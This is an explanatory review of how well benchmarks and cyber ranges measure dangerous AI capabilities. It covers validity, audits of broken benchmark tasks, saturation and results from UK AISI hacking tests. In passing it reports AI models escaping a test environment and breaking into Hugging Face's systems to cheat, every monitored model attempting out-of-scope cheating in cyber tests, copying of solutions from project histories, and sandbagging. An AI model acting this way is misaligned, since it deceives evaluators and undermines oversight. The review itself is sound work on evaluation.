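# How Well Benchmarks Measure Dangerous AI Capabilities, and What Is Known About How Capabilities Scale and Relate

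## What a dangerous-capability test is meant to show

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. AI developers test their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run tests. Four abilities get most of the attention. Cyber-offence means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Help with biological or chemical weapons means supplying knowledge or troubleshooting that a person would otherwise lack. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, with enough skill that it could be used for manipulation. Autonomous action means carrying out long tasks without supervision, including AI research, which could speed up progress in the other abilities.

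Lists of dangerous capabilities mostly agree, but they differ on some items, such as persuasion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, gives weapons, cyber operations and autonomous AI research as the usual subjects of assessment and omits persuasion. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes it in the form of harmful manipulation, which providers must always assess alongside weapons, cyber-offence and loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

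The tests also differ in cost and directness. The cheapest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets a developer compare a new model with an older one it already considers safe. A more direct test targets a bottleneck, the Frontier Model Forum's term for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe a would-be attacker must acquire before causing the harm. The most direct tests simulate a large part of the threat from end to end. For instance, novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with a model and some without.

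### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A tester observes only performance, and a model may have an ability but not display it because the prompt was poor, because it had no tools, because safety training leads it to refuse, or because it performs below its ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Success on a sound test is therefore stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure is.

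A propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. They start from item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a test-taker succeeds on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's capability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success. When θ equals b the chance is 50%, and from there more capability always helps. Propensities behave differently. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so success needs a level of risk aversion inside a band. Romero-Alvarado and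 colleagues model the band by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one. In experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The propensities were mild ones (a preference for red over blue, for example), so the experiment supports the distinction and tells us little about dangerous tendencies.

Risk differs from capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and both depend on much outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures an actor on a ladder below a gate. A state laboratory starts near the top and a novice near the bottom. A model adds some rungs but leaves others missing. For example, it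 may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't provide the centrifuges.

Dangerous behavior can also depend on both capability and propensity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A test of hacking skill alone would not have measured the models' inclination to do this.

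### From a score to a claim about risk

A developer who tests a model for hacking wants to know whether releasing it would make serious attacks more likely, but the test score is only indirect evidence of this. The usual account of the argument from test to conclusion comes from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recounts that Kane divided this argument into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implication. In a dangerous-capability test, scoring goes from the model's answers to a score on the test's tasks, generalisation from that score to ability on tasks of the same kind, extrapolation from there to ability in the world, and implication from that ability to a change in risk.

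On this view, validity is a property of a claim, not of a test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. A model that solves Olympiad problems can probably solve textbook linear algebra questions, but its success is much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

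**Scoring** can fail before anyone generalises from the result. A test must be reliable, meaning that repeated measurement gives similar results; if the same model solves 36 exercises on Monday and 22 on Tuesday, the test is unreliable. It also needs a scoring rule that gives higher scores to models that are better at the task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. The benchmark's metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records carry the label "unsafe", a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models in the comparison. R-Judge tests safety judgment rather than a dangerous ability, but any benchmark with a badly chosen metric can fail this way.

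Agents are models that act through tools over many steps, and a grader that checks only the end state may miss how an agent reached it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that such grading can credit agents with abilities they did not use and hide harmful steps on the way to a correct result. Even a perfectly consistent grader may apply the wrong rule. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repair, where an automatic rule decides each case and it remains unclear whether that rule captures the intended ability. Scores also stop being useful when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If three successive models score 98%, 99% and 98%, the benchmark cannot show which is the most able.

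*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three statistical conditions that together suffice for **generalisation** from a test's tasks to more tasks from the same source: the model must be independent of the test data (it must not have trained on the answers, for example), the tasks must be drawn independently from one population, and there must be enough of them. These conditions do not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, such as hacking or virology. A multiple-choice virology quiz has poor construct validity as a test of laboratory skill if a model can find the answers by eliminating implausible options. Reliability does not establish construct validity either, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out part of the ability every time (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

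Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, matters just as much. For example, an assessor might give a model a terminal, a memory and several attempts instead of one prompt and one reply. The software that supplies these things is called the harness. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that differences in elicitation changed results on certain agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did. Leaked answers raise a score and weak elicitation lowers it, so an assessor who suspects both cannot tell whether the score overstates or understates the model's ability.

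**Extrapolation** is the step from a test score to a claim about what a model can do outside the test. It depends on criterion validity, the degree to which test scores agree with results outside the test. A hacking benchmark has criterion validity if models that score higher also get further into real, defended networks during authorised trials. Such evidence is hard to collect for dangerous abilities, and the record in safer fields is mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. If dangerous-capability tests behave the same way, it is safer to infer that a model is weaker than the last one than to infer that it is below the danger level. Safety decisions often need the second inference.

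Benchmarks sometimes miss differences in how reliable models are. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which developers tuned models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

**Implication**, the step of inferring a change in risk, requires a comparison with the world without the model. This comparison is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. If 30% of novices complete a task with a model and 20% complete it with the internet alone, the uplift is 10 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" alone doesn't specify the study design or the quantity being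 estimated. Uplift on a task is also not enough to establish risk, which depends on who attempts the harm, how often, against what defences and with what materials. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which treats safety benchmarks as attempts at risk assessment, finds that scores can depend on chains of proxies whose validity the benchmarks' builders assume without justifying.

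Good evidence for each inference is still not enough, because each inference must also establish what the next one assumes. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that one study may test a bare model, another a product built on it, and a third the work of people who check the product's output. All three may be sound and use the term "legal reasoning" without any of them supplying the premise that the next one needs. In Reynolds's example, vendors cited the design of their legal-research tools to advertise them as free of invented content, but a later evaluation found such content in answers to more than 17% of queries. In dangerous-capability work, the evidence for different inferences often comes from different organisations, which makes such a mismatch easy to overlook.

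### Thirty-six of forty exercises

Suppose a model solves 36 of 40 "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score is 90%. If the exercises are independent draws from a larger population of similar ones, the 95% Wilson interval for the model's success rate on that population is about 77% to 96%.

Treating the exercises as independent is a strong assumption. Exercise writers often produce variations on a theme. If the 40 exercises were ten themes with four near-copies each, the evidence would be closer to nine successes out of ten, and the interval would run from about 60% to 98%. Intervals of this kind also don't account for leaked answers. If solutions were on the web before training, the model may have memorized some of them, and adding more equally public exercises would narrow the interval without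 correcting the error.

The average also doesn't show which exercises the model failed. Four failures scattered at random suggest occasional mistakes, but if all four were on the only exercises that require a previously unknown vulnerability, the model may lack a particular skill, perhaps the one that matters most. The model solved 36 exercises with one harness and one limit on attempts, and it might have solved all 40 with a better harness.

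The Frontier Model Forum warns that exercises of this type capture limited aspects of real cyber threats. Each exercise is usually a separate problem that its writer knows can be solved, whereas breaking into a company's network takes a series of steps, some of them while defenders are watching. A generous assumption is that each step of a real attack is as easy as an exercise. If an attack has ten such steps and one failure ends it, a 90% success rate per step gives a 35% chance of completing the attack. At the two ends of the interval, the chance is 7% and 66%, so moderate uncertainty about the exercises produces very large uncertainty about the attack.

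The test could also understate the danger, because an attacker may retry a failed step or move on to another target. An attacker with a 35% chance of getting into each of ten independent targets has about a 99% chance of getting into at least one. Which calculation applies depends on the threat the assessor has in mind, and cannot be determined from the 36 solved exercises.

Even with a firm estimate of the attack rate, we would not know how much the model changes the risk. A skilled criminal group may already do as well without the model and gain little beyond savings in time and labour, while a novice may gain a great deal. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. An attacker might also combine it with a second model that is strong where this one is weak, which tests of single models do not cover. The exercises are still useful, since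 a model that solved only two of them under serious elicitation would give less cause for concern than one that solved 36. But the 90% figure measures only performance on these exercises, and the safety claim depends on several further facts that they do not provide.

### Untested abilities and future models

Assessors cannot test every ability, because realistic trials are slow and expensive, and some tests would require a model to take part in the dangerous activity itself. They therefore infer untested abilities from tested ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks of mathematics, science and general problem-solving partly because, if scores on them correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, a developer can judge a high-risk field without testing it exhaustively. The inference fails when a model improves in one narrow field but not elsewhere. Its reliability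 depends on how capabilities relate across many models, including whether a single general factor accounts for most of the variation in their scores.

Tests also cover only models that already exist, but decisions about training runs, security and staffing have to be made earlier. Assessors therefore use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss or score from its size, data or computing power. A scaling law may predict average performance well but fail to predict when a particular skill will appear. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" only for abilities that appear unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training. EU law already uses computing power as a rough guide to risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than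 10^25 floating-point operations, whatever its test scores.

Test results can affect which safeguards a developer applies to a model and which legal duties come with it. Several large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A low score can support a rule-out argument, which infers that a model cannot cause a particular harm because it failed the test. The thresholds can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one framework for relying on "material uplift" without stating how much uplift is material. In the EU, benchmarks are among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk, which brings heavier legal duties. The European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026,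 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

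## Reviews and audits of the benchmarks

A reviewer can find many of a benchmark's faults without running a model on it, by checking how its builders defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, wrote the answer key and reported the scores. Most published reviews cover benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. These reviews are also relevant to dangerous capabilities, because developers use general benchmarks in safety decisions and often build dangerous-capability tests with the same methods, such as multiple-choice questions and automatic scoring.

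### Definitions, samples and coverage

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a screen by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the experts recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how they were scored and what the article concluded. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, uses school word problems as tasks, and counts an answer as correct if it exactly matches the right one.

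Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 of the articles. Their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

About 22% of the articles did not define the ability they set out to measure. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, as benchmarks of "harmlessness" often do. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For their tasks, 12.3% relied entirely on easily obtained data and another 27.0% relied on it in part (elsewhere Bean and colleagues seem to give 27.0% as the total). Such data can subtly bias a test. For instance, problems from an exam that forbids calculators have numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers.

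Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the others must judge for themselves whether a two-point lead is noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the ability being tested precisely, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, state the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked answers, use statistics to compare models, analyse models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Keeping other skills from affecting the score is especially relevant to safety. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a special format, which some models have trouble producing. On a virology test, a model that gave the right answer in the wrong format would look safer than it is.

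The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. These include many dangerous-capability tests, so the review's percentages may not apply to them.

A well-made benchmark may also leave out the abilities that matter most for safety. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks, five of which developers cite in their own reports, with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was chosen to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75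 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

The model assigned 31 questions to offensive cyber ability, 17 to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five to autonomy. It assigned none to evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. It assigned more than 100,000 to the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), largely because the labelling treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

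The small counts are less certain than the agreement scores suggest. If the model's count of cyber questions is right, a sample of 597 questions would contain only about 0.1 cyber questions on average, so the experts' labels can't show how often the model misses them. Still, cyber-offence would reach 1% of the total only if the model had missed more than 1,900 such questions.

A more important limitation is that Prandi and colleagues examined six general benchmarks, not tests built to measure dangerous capabilities. Their survey of developers' reports lists biosecurity tests under the name SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but these are not among the six. They also excluded coding benchmarks, which are relevant to AI research, and they acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR.

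The study shows that an MMLU score is not direct evidence about self-replication, and that a developer who reports only benchmarks like these six hasn't assessed much of what the Code lists. It doesn't show that nobody tests for these abilities. General scores might still predict dangerous abilities indirectly, but showing this requires data on both.

### Scores that no longer separate models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a new type of model may lead to clear differences in scores again.

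Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. When the real gap is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues classify S values of 0.7 or higher as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

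The number 29 depends heavily on the sample size used in the formula. The usual standard error for a 400-question benchmark would use a sample size of 400, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root, 20, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, S is 0.86 (high saturation) with a sample size of 20, but 0.05 (low saturation) with 400. When they repeated the analysis with full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

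Saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and number of questions. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions make the SE in the formula smaller. Expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than others of comparable age.

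Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as those with multiple-choice or other closed answers, and avoiding templated questions didn't reliably help. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant mainly because they were newer. Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't work.

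Models also score near the maximum on some hacking tests and on METR's suite of timed tasks. When scores are that high, a test can't rule out a dangerous capability or show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

### Broken tasks

Forty of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked test data. Audits of three prominent benchmarks found many such problems, even where experts had already checked the tasks.

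SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for behavior the description didn't ask for. For example, one problem described a single bug but included tests for three.

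The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a model could legitimately score at most 83.6%. This ceiling could explain much of the recent slowdown, in which the best reported score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that the training data for GPT-5.2 and other companies' models included some of the solutions.

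OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because many of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in the public set are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, also reviewed the suspects and found 249. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both would have missed any broken ones among them.

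If 30% of tasks are impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score is 70%. But the best reported score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so even an incomplete fix passes. The ceiling in the table includes those tasks.

| | AI agents with a researcher | Human engineers |
|---|---|---|
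| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Ceiling if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Ceiling with those tasks added back | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Distance from 80.3% | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |

Even a model that solved every sound task would therefore have needed another 26 to 37 passes on tasks that reviewers considered unfair. It may have passed them by guessing what the hidden tests checked, remembering the original fix from training, or finding that fix during the test. The reviewers may also have been too strict. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

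Hyrax (2026), a company blog, gives a second-hand account of an experiment by Cursor, which makes coding software. Cursor reportedly found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet. If those figures are right, looking up answers could account for all of the excess over the ceiling.

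A test that rejects correct solutions makes a capable model look weak, which could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, and the likely result is unnecessary caution.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found errors on a similar scale in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Each answer earns one point or none, so a model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong reference answer would have received no points.

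According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, the ranking was more reliable than the scores, but capability thresholds depend on the scores.

### What developers conclude from their results

In 2025, critics of AI developers' published evaluations argued that the companies seldom explained why their results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests the company reported, and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI described as approaching saturation. OpenAI still placed o3 below its high-risk threshold and did not say what result would have changed that decision. Google DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison.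 Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

The critics also suspected weak elicitation. On one Google DeepMind test of AI research ability, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A developer could usually publish the score that would worry it without publishing the questions, though it may have good reasons to keep some details private, especially in biology, where the questions themselves could be hazardous.

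OpenAI's audits in 2026 answer part of this criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, and it has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. However, the audits only establish whether tasks measure coding ability correctly, not what level of coding ability would be dangerous. The standard is harder for the system cards that developers publish with their 2026 models. For each test that a safety conclusion relies on, a card would have to give the result that would have reversed the conclusion, and explain why. More test results, or more accurate ones, would not be enough.

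Audits look for defects in a benchmark, so they can't show what its scores imply about harm. If engineers fixed every task in SWE-bench Pro and blocked access to the solutions, the score would be a good measure of how well a model repairs this kind of software. Establishing whether the score also predicts harm (its criterion validity) requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

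## Automated tests of cyber-offence

Cyber-offence is easier to test realistically than most dangerous abilities, because a model can attack a practice computer with the same tools a human attacker would use, without harming anyone. The tests range from written questions to simulated company networks. Evaluators mostly adopted the realistic tests because models had mastered the simpler ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. It began with chat-based probing, then added capture-the-flag exercises and later simulations of whole attacks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

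### Questions and exercises

The least realistic test is a set of questions about vulnerabilities, tools and defences, scored against an answer key. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's knowledge from its capabilities, and these questions test only knowledge. They don't test what an attacker has to do, such as choosing a target, running commands and recovering when something fails. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't carry out an attack alone, but a good score is weak evidence of danger because textbooks contain the same facts.

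In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to act to find a piece of hidden text, called the flag, and it succeeds if it submits that text. Cybench, the best-known public set, has 40 professional-level exercises. The US government's institute for AI testing, US AISI (2024), used it to assess OpenAI's o1 model. The British institute, AISI, has its own suite, which sorts tasks by the experience a person would need. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 70-task version with 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field.

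Models progressed through these levels quickly. According to AISI's review of trends, they were completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and their first expert-level tasks in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. That percentage may be based on few tasks. If a level contains only eight, a model's results on one task can change the average by up to 12.5 percentage points.

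Capture-the-flag exercises leave out the defenders, the long sequence of steps in a real break-in, and the choice of target. The practice system also contains little of the irrelevant activity that an attacker would have to sift through on a company's machines.

The flag can mislead, since the scorer checks only whether the model submitted the right text. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had monitored for cheating in cyber tests had tried to cheat, meaning it took actions outside the task's permitted scope. The share of runs with such attempts ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If every attempt by GPT-5.4 had worked, and each of those runs would otherwise have failed, cheating would have added 14 percentage points to its success rate. The true effect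 is probably smaller, but an evaluator has to read the run records to find out.

### Flaws in real software

Other tests use real programs instead of purpose-built puzzles. ExploitGym has 898 tasks drawn from ordinary applications, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Each task supplies an input that triggers a flaw, and the model must turn it into a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the program shouldn't allow. The best results listed in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) are 157 working exploits (17% of tasks) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

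ExploitBench, a smaller set of 41 tasks, gives credit for partial progress. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They switched off the safeguards on the American models in the comparison to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average scores of 76.2% for the leading American models and 32.2% for Kimi K3. At the highest level, where the attacker gains full control of the target system, the American models succeeded on 20 tasks and Kimi K3 on none. For a threat that requires full control, the number of successes at this level is the relevant measure, rather than the average score.

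Because ExploitGym supplies the triggering input, it doesn't test whether a model can discover a flaw. The model also doesn't have to decide which software is worth attacking or get its exploit past a victim's defences. Gekker and colleagues explain why discovery is difficult to test fairly. The model may remember the solution if the flaw was in its training data, or find a description online if it wasn't. Cutting off the internet prevents the model from looking up the flaw but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have access. An unpublished flaw in real software would avoid these problems, but such flaws are scarce, and anyone who knows of one ought to report it so that the maker can fix it.

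### "The Last Ones"

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. AISI counts how many steps it completes before it finishes or reaches its limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

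In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the results for that checkpoint and for GPT-5.5. The latest result in the table, for Kimi K3, comes from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, calculated here assuming the runs are independent.

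| Model | Reported | Complete runs | Average steps | Interval for completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 2% to 40% |

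The leading American models in the July comparison averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's single success matters because Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model outside Moonshot's control.

The range is more realistic than a capture-the-flag exercise because the model has to connect many steps and keep track of what it has learned. It is still an easy target, because its designers arranged the weaknesses so that a route to the end always exists. It also has no defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once it has access to them, and said it could not tell whether the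 model would succeed against a well-defended network.

A failed run is also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the record of steps doesn't show whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan over a long task. The same difficulty arises with a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed this range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was no evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.

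### What ten runs can establish

A single complete run proves that a model can finish this network under these conditions, if it used only permitted means. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, and the intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap heavily.

The counts are also weak evidence for ranking the models. If the two checkpoints were equally able and had nine completions between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. A gap like the one between the first checkpoint and Opus 4.6, three completions against none, would arise by chance about 21% of the time. Only the comparison between the newer checkpoint and Opus 4.6 is clear, since a split of six to none would arise by chance about 1% of the time. AISI's ranking is probably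 right, because the average number of steps and the results on "Cooling Tower" also support it, but the completions alone would not establish it.

More runs would help and needn't be expensive. About 40 runs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI estimates that a full run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400.

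A small change in a model's reliability on each step can cause a large change in its completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model that finished 30% of runs would succeed at 96.3% of individual steps, and one that finished 60% would succeed at 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one, but the calculation shows why a model may go from never finishing to finishing often within a few months. For the same reason, the average number of completed steps can give an earlier warning than the number of complete runs.

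Extra runs on "The Last Ones" would not show how a model performs on other networks. Ten attempts at the same range show how the model's results vary by chance on one network, which one team designed. AISI similarly treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its larger suite of short tasks. To predict success against companies in general, an evaluator would need many ranges that differ in the ways companies do.

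### The cyber time horizon

With so few ranges, AISI uses its short tasks to measure the speed of progress. It expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then measures how often a model solves tasks of different lengths and calculates the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to solve 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens on each.

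AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not publish a third doubling time, because it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

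The change from eight months to 4.7 may partly reflect how few models AISI had to fit, with even fewer for its earlier estimates. However, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

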